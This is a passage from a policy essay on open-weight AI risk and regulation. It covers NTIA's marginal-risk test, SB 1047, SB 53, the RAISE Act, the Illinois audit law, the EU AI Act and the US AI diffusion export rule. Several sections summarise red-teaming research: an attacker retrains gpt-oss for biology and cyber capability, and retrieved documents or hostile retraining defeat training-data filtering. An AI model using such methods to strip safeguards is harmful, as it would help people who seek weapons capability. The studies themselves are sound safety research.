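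Defenders of the test can reply that blocking one model achieves little if people can download a similar one. NTIA valued the comparison because it keeps the government from treating open models more harshly than other technology with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But the agency also wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. NTIA's grid avoids the moving baseline because its trigger is whether an average person could make a weapon using the model, even if the model is only slightly better than the previous one.

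Fixed thresholds seem better for governments, while the marginal test remains useful to a developer deciding on a single release. But a threshold must take effect before any open model crosses it, because restricting later models would not remove an ability that is already openly available. Officials would therefore have to act on what closed models can do, before open models catch up.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

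Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of safety when anyone can retrain the model.

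They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

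Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The evidence for this is reasonable, though one result fits it less well. On a troubleshooting test based on procedures that experts had written down from their own laboratory work, gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models, even before the extra training. The models are unlikely to have seen those questions before, so this lead deserves more weight than a lead on a public test.

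The study may have overstated the added risk because OpenAI did not retrain the competing models, which may have been closer to gpt-oss than they appeared. It may instead have understated the risk, since a determined attacker might gather better training data or build better tools than the researchers did. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error of several points. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although outside groups gave feedback.

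The comparison with o3 was also out of date by the time of the release, because OpenAI had already treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology that July. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, so they recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

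Developers can also make open weights safer by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. Their two-stage filter, which used a small classifier to check suspicious documents, needed less than 1% as much computing power as training.

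The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of biology questions. They found that a model could score 46% on the multiple-choice version simply by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that models could guess and also ran a harder version without a list of choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities did not suffer.

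The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of retraining, on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text, as a small developer might do to adapt a model to its business, did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid another safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

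The protection failed when a relevant document accompanied the question, because the models could still read and use it. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood document access and hostile retraining together. A legitimate biology laboratory could use the same gap by supplying its own documents to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the dangerous documents may not need the model much.

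These results may not fully apply to frontier models, because the experimental models were small and deliberately trained only to a modest level, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. OpenAI had a less encouraging result when it roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two findings are compatible if a model can learn a subject from half the usual material but not from almost none.

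### Proposals for graded release

If some open models are harmless and others are not, the rules could vary by model. *Beyond the Binary* and Toh and Jain both propose tiers that would do this. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government safety institutes and outside experts define the thresholds, and that governments invest in defences so that more models could be opened safely. Both proposals would require those releasing a model to provide evidence that it is safe, whereas NTIA would have required proof of danger before restricting one.

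The commentary in AI Frontiers argues for the opposite default, which is to permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that society could not reduce more cheaply another way. But it accepts compulsory outside testing and a written explanation of the decision to release. The two sides could therefore agree on testing while disagreeing about what to do when the results are unclear, as they often are.

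Companies already grade their releases informally. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, and Meta suggested in 2025 that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. One concern in the commentary is that small firms will have to rent the best models from a few large suppliers. This would harm them, but less than losing open models altogether, and delaying open release gives researchers time to learn what a new generation of models can do before it can no longer be recalled.

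Under informal grading, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A common standard would address this problem, but only if the main countries developing AI adopted it. The cost of testing would also matter to small developers. OpenAI's study simulated an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and relied on the company's own training system. Few universities or start-ups could do the same for their own models, so requiring it of everyone would leave open release mostly to large companies.

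## Laws that try to spare small developers

A common complaint about regulation, including costly testing rules, is that it protects the firms that already lead a market. In AI the complaint became prominent in 2023, when some industry leaders asked the US government to license the most powerful models. Legislators have since tried to address it by setting thresholds that exempt small developers. California, New York and Illinois now base their thresholds on computing power and revenue, while the European Union relies mainly on computing power.

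### Licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that his company supported licensing, with risk assessments before a model's release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for how regulators might approve frontier models, lists others who took a similar view. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that licences should guarantee a model's security before anyone deployed it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted to make licences conditional on risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting, and to let the regulator audit applicants.

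*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper led by Markus Anderljung, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A regulator might grant a development licence only to a firm that was well protected against theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each new training run. The paper recommends neither licence for the models of 2023, because the burden could be out of proportion to the risk, but says licensing may become justified if models could seriously endanger the public.

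Critics called the licensing proposals regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. If OpenAI helped to write the licence conditions, they might closely match what OpenAI already did. A new competitor would then need permission from an agency advised by the competitor's largest rivals.

Rules can favour large firms even when nobody has captured the regulator, because many compliance costs don't depend on a firm's size. A hypothetical duty might cost every developer, large or small, $2 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice.

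| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
| $50 million | 4% |
| $100 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

Exempting firms below a revenue threshold solves most of this problem. Because the cost is fixed, it is heaviest, as a share of revenue, for a firm just above the threshold. A $2 million cost is at most 2% of a covered firm's revenue if the threshold is $100 million, and at most 0.4% if it is $500 million. A firm takes on the whole cost in the year after it crosses the threshold, but few would stop growing to avoid a cost of 0.4% of revenue.

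Getting a licence also takes time. An incumbent can keep selling its current model while it waits six months for approval of the next one, whereas a start-up with no other product earns nothing during the wait. Exempting the start-up removes the delay, but then nobody checks its model before release.

Supporters of licensing could reply that it would apply only to frontier models, which small developers were not training, and that a rule can be justified even if the company proposing it would benefit. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year after Altman's testimony, which is some evidence against the claim that it simply wanted rules to burden its rivals. It is not proof, since a company can want a national licence that it expects to help design and still dislike a state law that exposes it to lawsuits.

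### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The second cut-off is called a compute threshold. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and assess before release whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but they would not have needed a licence.

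The bill also covered projects that adapted somebody else's model if the third party had spent $10 million or more on them, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A start-up that spent $200,000 adapting a covered model would have been well below this threshold. Wiener cited the thresholds in defending the bill, and West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) notes that they would have exempted most smaller start-ups.

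Critics still argued that the bill was vague and would concentrate power in the largest AI companies. Its opponents included the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, while the equally prominent Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The thresholds answer the claim that start-ups would have had to write safety plans, but not a more indirect objection about the firms that supply start-ups with open weights.

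The bill's duties extended to modified versions of a covered model, so a company that published its weights would have had to consider harm from thousands of cheap adaptations it could not supervise. Keeping the weights private would have been the surest way to limit the company's legal risk. The start-up with the $200,000 project would then have lost its supplier, even though it had no legal duty of its own. The shutdown requirement also worried open-source developers, because they can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Wiener narrowed that requirement, and in August 2024 he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care.

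Nobody knows how many developers would have stopped publishing weights, because the bill never took effect and no court interpreted it. The bill posed a real risk to small developers, but a smaller one than people implied when they said it regulated start-ups. That risk would have depended mostly on how lawyers at a few large companies interpreted the bill.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and size instead of their actual risks. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.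 He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's reasoning does little to help small developers, who had complained that the bill might affect too many people. He objected that it left out models like theirs. A law that closely followed his argument would require them to show that their models were safe, or at least to find out whether they were dangerous.

### What SB 53 changed

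Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the one for $100 million in training costs, and adds one for $500 million in annual revenue. The two thresholds divide developers into three groups. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes an explicit aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

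| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Has trained one, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers |
| Has trained one, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, and also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report regularly on risks from internal use, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

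The short report only has to give a way to contact the developer and its website, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Only the largest developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation.

SB 53 requires much less of large companies than SB 1047 would have. They must write a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but SB 53 does not include SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care. It also restricts open weights less. A large developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights, but the law does not forbid publishing them or require a developer to be able to shut down every copy.

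The duties became lighter as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, legislators responded to opposition by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. The higher revenue threshold cuts the maximum burden of the hypothetical $2 million duty from 2% of revenue to 0.4%. It also removes the main duties from companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, though these companies are not small.

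Another weakness of the revenue threshold is that a young laboratory can raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and still have only the lighter duties. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which delays the heavier duties further if sales grow quickly. A small subsidiary can't avoid the heavier duties as easily, because the law adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

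The definition of catastrophic risk avoids a problem with marginal-risk tests, whose baseline rises as more dangerous models are released. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage because a model helps with weapons, commits a crime autonomously or escapes control. It excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites to show that its model adds no risk, but it cannot cite a rival's equally dangerous model.

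SB 53 also revived CalCompute, a proposal in SB 1047 for a public computing cluster that would serve start-ups, researchers and community groups. The law only sets up a consortium of 14 people from universities, labour groups, public-interest organisations and technical fields, who must design the cluster, estimate its cost and recommend who should use it. Their plan is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

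If California built CalCompute, it could give small developers computing power, which exemptions cannot. An exempt university still lacks the processors to run or retrain a large open model. However, the cluster would need enough capacity to make a difference, and its managers would have to choose among applicants. The law leaves the cluster's capacity and the selection of users to the consortium.

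### New York's change of threshold

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version placed its main duties on developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research, according to JD Supra.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The revised act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also cuts the maximum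 penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

Having the same thresholds in two states makes compliance simpler. But New York's original test was better in one respect, because it would have covered a rich laboratory with no sales. Almost no small developer has spent $100 million on computing, and a firm that has can probably afford a duty that costs $2 million, so the revenue test protects companies that don't obviously need it.

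The amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. The department could settle unclear points without new legislation, but small developers will have to track its rules as well as the statute to know what applies to them.

### Illinois and the market for auditors

Illinois chose the same compute and revenue thresholds but went further than California on enforcement. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual outside audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety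 Law* (2026).

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

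The same text would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers would also pay a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of administering the act. In a hypothetical case where that cost was $3 million and six companies split it equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The cost of audits and administration would therefore fall on the developers best able to afford it.

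The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Their support seems unlikely to be an attempt to burden small rivals, which are exempt. The two companies may have had other commercial reasons, such as hoping that a manageable law would prevent a harsher one. The cost of audits would also burden a medium-sized competitor more than it would OpenAI or Anthropic, but only once the competitor's revenue exceeded $500 million.

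California's legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then removed them. In one opposition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked agreed procedures, rules of conduct and enough resources. The groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but their objection was reasonable, because a company could satisfy an audit requirement by hiring a friendly consultant if no one had decided what a competent auditor should do.

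Later in 2026 Newsom signed two bills intended to create that profession. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, while SB 813 governs how outside organisations assess models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Working groups under a state agency will identify safety standards, and approved "independent verification organizations" will assess the models.

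A voluntary standard can still become expensive for small developers. Before SB 813 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill's standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks". For example, hospitals and banks might start to buy only from assessed suppliers. If an assessment cost $200,000, that would be 4% of revenue for a firm earning $5 million and 0.04% for one earning $500 million. Assessment could also help an unknown firm by giving customers a reason to trust it other than its reputation. Which effect is larger will depend on the price and on whether the working groups design a cheaper assessment for low-risk models.

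An earlier version of SB 813 reserved one of seven seats on a standards commission for a business with fewer than 100 workers, which would have given small firms a direct vote. The published description of the signed law mentions working groups open to stakeholders, but large companies can more easily afford to attend them.

### Licensing returns

By 2026 some people in the industry again wanted a regulator with power over releases. In a June essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI regulation to aviation safety. He proposed that models above a compute threshold undergo mandatory outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

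This is close to the deployment licence proposed in 2023, and the same suspicion applies when a leading developer asks for it. Amodei had a stronger safety argument than Altman had in 2023 because models had become much more capable. But the power to stop a release affects competition more than a duty to publish a framework does. A new company could spend most of its money training a model and then have to wait for an overworked evaluator. Small developers below the threshold would avoid the wait unless they planned to build on the blocked model.

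In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill under which the government would license auditors instead of AI developers. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which includes independent audits, a uniform national standard and duties that vary by developer size. A single standard would help companies that operate in several states, but it could prevent states from trying stricter rules.

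### The European Union's lower compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

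The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of a developer's revenue. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, but in the EU it would start with the same systemic-risk duties as Google. The start-up could argue that its model did not pose systemic risk despite the computing power used. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it. This makes the EU's rule more flexible than California's but less predictable for developers.

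Open models are partly exempt. Developers who publish the weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the documentation for regulators and downstream firms. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The exemption therefore helps a university publishing a modest model more than a company publishing one near the frontier.

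A firm that adapts a model can become a provider with its own duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this usually happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 10^24. Most small developers use a tiny fraction of that, and a firm that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification.

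The act also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under official supervision. Its general penalty rules cap a small firm's fine at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and a larger firm's at the higher. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponement gives a small firm selling recruitment software more time to comply, but it doesn't change the compute threshold for models.

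### A cheap model that escapes the threshold

A compute threshold works well if dangerous abilities always require a lot of computing power. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, weakens the link between computing power and danger. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and another firm trains a smaller model on that model's outputs with 5 × 10^24. If the smaller model keeps most of a dangerous skill, it may be nearly as harmful as the original, yet it falls below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

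Under SB 53, a developer must count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other changes as well as for the original training, so it can't stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing the work into stages. But a distilled model is usually a separate model, and the law does not mention the computing power used to produce the answers it was trained on.

New York's original act treated a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if it had similar abilities and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This would have stopped a large company from avoiding its duties by releasing a cheap copy. It would have done little about an outsider who distilled the company's model, because the act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute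 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, so legislators appear to have dropped the clause.

Regulators could avoid the problem by testing what each model can do, but every small developer would then have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it. Those tests are one of the main costs that thresholds are meant to spare small developers. Governments could reduce this cost by testing models that raise concern themselves, as the Commission could under its power to designate smaller models. That seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone, although an open-weight model might spread widely before officials examined it.

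Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, while growing budgets bring more models above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour simple numbers over tests of ability. The department can only recommend changes, because legislators removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

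### A small firm that adapts a large model

A law could make the opposite mistake by treating a start-up as a frontier developer because it adapted a frontier model. A firm with $5 million in revenue might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^21, adding 0.0005% to the total. The adapted model is above California's threshold if the original training counts, and SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run".

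SB 53's definition of a frontier developer probably protects the start-up, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used only 10^21 operations. The engrossed Illinois text omits those words and defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This most naturally refers to the developer's own training, but it is more open to dispute. A sentence stating that developers need not count computing power that others used would remove the doubt.

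Even on the less favourable reading, the start-up would have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is far below $500 million. If a large company took control of it, the parent's revenue would count too, and the start-up could have to publish a full safety framework.

The more likely gap is in reporting. If the start-up is not a frontier developer and its adapted model causes a serious incident, SB 53 does not require it to tell the state. The original developer must report incidents involving its models only after discovering them, and it may never learn of one involving a copy of its weights on someone else's computer. The start-up could still report voluntarily, because SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports. Legislators could require a brief incident report from anyone who adapts a frontier model, without also requiring a safety framework or an audit, which would cost a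 small firm nothing in a year without an incident.

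## The 2025 US rule that ranked countries by access

The American state laws exempt smaller developers, but export controls can shut out a developer of any size because of where it is based. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into three groups. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, restricted exports of model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, so its main requirements never applied.

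### Three groups and a national cap

The first group contained the US and 18 allies and partners whose governments, in BIS's view, prevented the diversion of technology and whose firms would use AI in ways that served shared interests. The middle group was much larger, with about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) lists India, Switzerland and Mexico among them.

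| Group | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The US and 18 allies, including the UK, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No cap, but buyers had to certify that they would follow the rules | Companies based there could store them in most of the world, under security conditions |
| About 120 other countries | A national cap, with exemptions | Licences normally refused to companies based there |
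| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Licences normally refused, as before | Licences normally refused |

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group. Poland and Portugal were in the middle one. A company's access depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated, so the London office of an Indian start-up did not qualify for the treatment given to British firms.

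The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), capped each middle-group country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 advanced processors, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with the US on export controls, energy and technology security. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the cap.

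The cap of 50,000 processors covered a whole country, while Meta alone had expected to own seven times as many. A single owner running all 50,000 together at 40% of their peak speed could train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. But the country's banks, hospitals, ministries and cloud companies would have had to share the chips.

The cap was also the same for every country in the group, whatever its population, so it allowed one processor for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 28,000 in India.

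### Small orders and trusted cloud companies

The rule exempted small orders from both the licence requirement and the cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year under this exemption, or about 1,700 advanced processors. The buyer had to sign a short certificate, and the seller had to send it to BIS. According to the White House, most chip orders were this small, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

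A start-up would rarely have reached the limit. At an assumed $25,000 each, 1,700 processors cost $42.5 million, excluding the building and electricity. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need nearly five years to carry out 10^26 operations. The exemption therefore gave small developers plenty of room without letting one buyer quickly train a frontier model.

Large companies could apply to become a "validated end user", which removed the need for individual licences. There were two versions:

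- **Universal status** was open to companies based in the first group. They could place up to 25% of their AI computing power outside that group, and up to 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US.
- **National status** was open to companies based anywhere except the embargoed countries. It covered one country at a time, and a company's allowance there rose from about 40,000 processors in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

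Processors bought under either status did not count towards the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. An American cloud company with a million processors could therefore have put 70,000 in Kenya, although all Kenyan buyers without special status had to share 50,000. The rule mainly limited how much computing power in a middle-group country could belong to companies that the US had not approved, rather than the country's total.

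### Who could handle the paperwork

The regulation set out the conditions for validated status in 18 paragraphs. A company had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server halls could not have windows. Each site needed guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The company also had to vet staff, stop relying on advanced Chinese chips, account for its processors twice a year and keep records for five years. An applicant for national status normally had to list its current and potential customers, and its approval could depend on an agreement between its own government and the US government, which no start-up could negotiate.

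A large American cloud company that already sold to federal agencies would have met many of these conditions. If compliance cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, it would come to $15 per processor for a company with 200,000 processors and $1,500 for one with 2,000.

Start-ups could avoid all this by buying processors in small quantities or renting them. The rule put no new restrictions on using models through an API, and customers in the middle group could still rent processors for most purposes. Approved cloud companies could also let these customers fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of the operations used in its original training, a limit few small developers would come near.

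A medium-sized local cloud company was in the worst position. To buy 5,000 processors, it could spread the purchase over three years under the small-order exemption or apply for licences. Each application needed a purchase order, each licence generally lasted a year, and the processors counted against the national cap. Its American competitor needed only one approval to build in dozens of countries. As a result, local start-ups would have had fewer suppliers to choose from, and a larger share of those would have been foreign.

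### The first export control on weights

Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the controls on model weights as the first of their kind. They covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS used computing power as a stand-in for ability. The controls also applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a laboratory in Mumbai could have needed a US licence to export its own model.

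BIS exempted all models with published weights from the licence requirement, in line with its general practice, and cited NTIA's 2024 report on open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, quotes BIS's judgement that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The essay argues that exemptions like this one made the control largely symbolic.

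That criticism is partly right. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to a vetted bank in India, but not to post them online for everybody, including the Chinese military. However, the companies with the most advanced closed models had strong commercial reasons not to publish their weights. The control still affected those companies because it set security standards for the foreign data centres where they stored weights. Theft from such a data centre was a more realistic danger than a deliberate sale to an adversary.

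Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a second exemption, which covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. For instance, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. This kept BIS from restricting abilities that anyone could download, but every stronger open model would also have loosened the restrictions on closed ones.

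### The arguments for and against the caps

BIS's main concern was diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It considered weights even harder to protect, since a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and it saw some risk even in allied countries. BIS also wanted the largest clusters and most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that researchers could study each generation of models before it was available worldwide. OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-2 was similar, but it staged the release by model size rather than by country.

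The evidence of diversion is a good reason to check who ends up with large shipments, but a weaker one for a uniform cap, which treated Switzerland like a country with known smuggling routes. BIS argued that the caps would encourage companies to qualify for validated status and accept its security conditions. A determined smuggler could also have evaded the caps by using front companies. Thirty that hid their common owner could each have imported 1,700 processors in a year, for a total of 51,000.

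Industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip makers stood to lose any sales above the caps, and customers they turned away might have bought from Chinese competitors. Cloud companies would have had to plan their data centres around the 7% and 25% limits. Governments in the middle group objected partly over status and partly over dependence, since the easiest way for them to get more computing power was to invite in an American company.

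The Trump administration adopted several of these complaints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", but gave no estimate of either harm. On the same day, officials warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so they evidently regarded Chinese suppliers as real competition.

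### How much of the gap comes from export rules

The rule cannot have caused the gap in computing power that existed in 2025, because nobody enforced its caps. Earlier US controls may explain part of the gap. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced processors, as did companies based in China and other embargoed countries wherever they operated. Companies from at least 80 of the roughly 120 middle-group countries could therefore generally buy these processors without a licence. If those countries had few processors, the main reason must have been something else, such as a lack of money, electricity or customers.

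If the caps had taken effect, they would have limited only countries that could afford more than 50,000 processors. The table compares three invented countries with Meta and its 350,000 processors. It again assumes that each processor costs $25,000 and that no company has validated status.

| Processors the country could afford | Cost | Processors under the cap | Shortfall against Meta | Part of the shortfall due to the cap |
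|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $125 million | 5,000 | 345,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | $1 billion | 40,000 | 310,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | $5 billion | 50,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |

Removing the cap changes nothing for the two poorer countries, but the cap accounts for half of the richest country's shortfall. The rule would therefore have done the most damage to ambitious middle-income and wealthy countries, such as India or Switzerland, and very little to the countries furthest behind. It could still have hurt the poorer ones later if their demand had grown and BIS had kept the caps after 2027.

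### What replaced the rule

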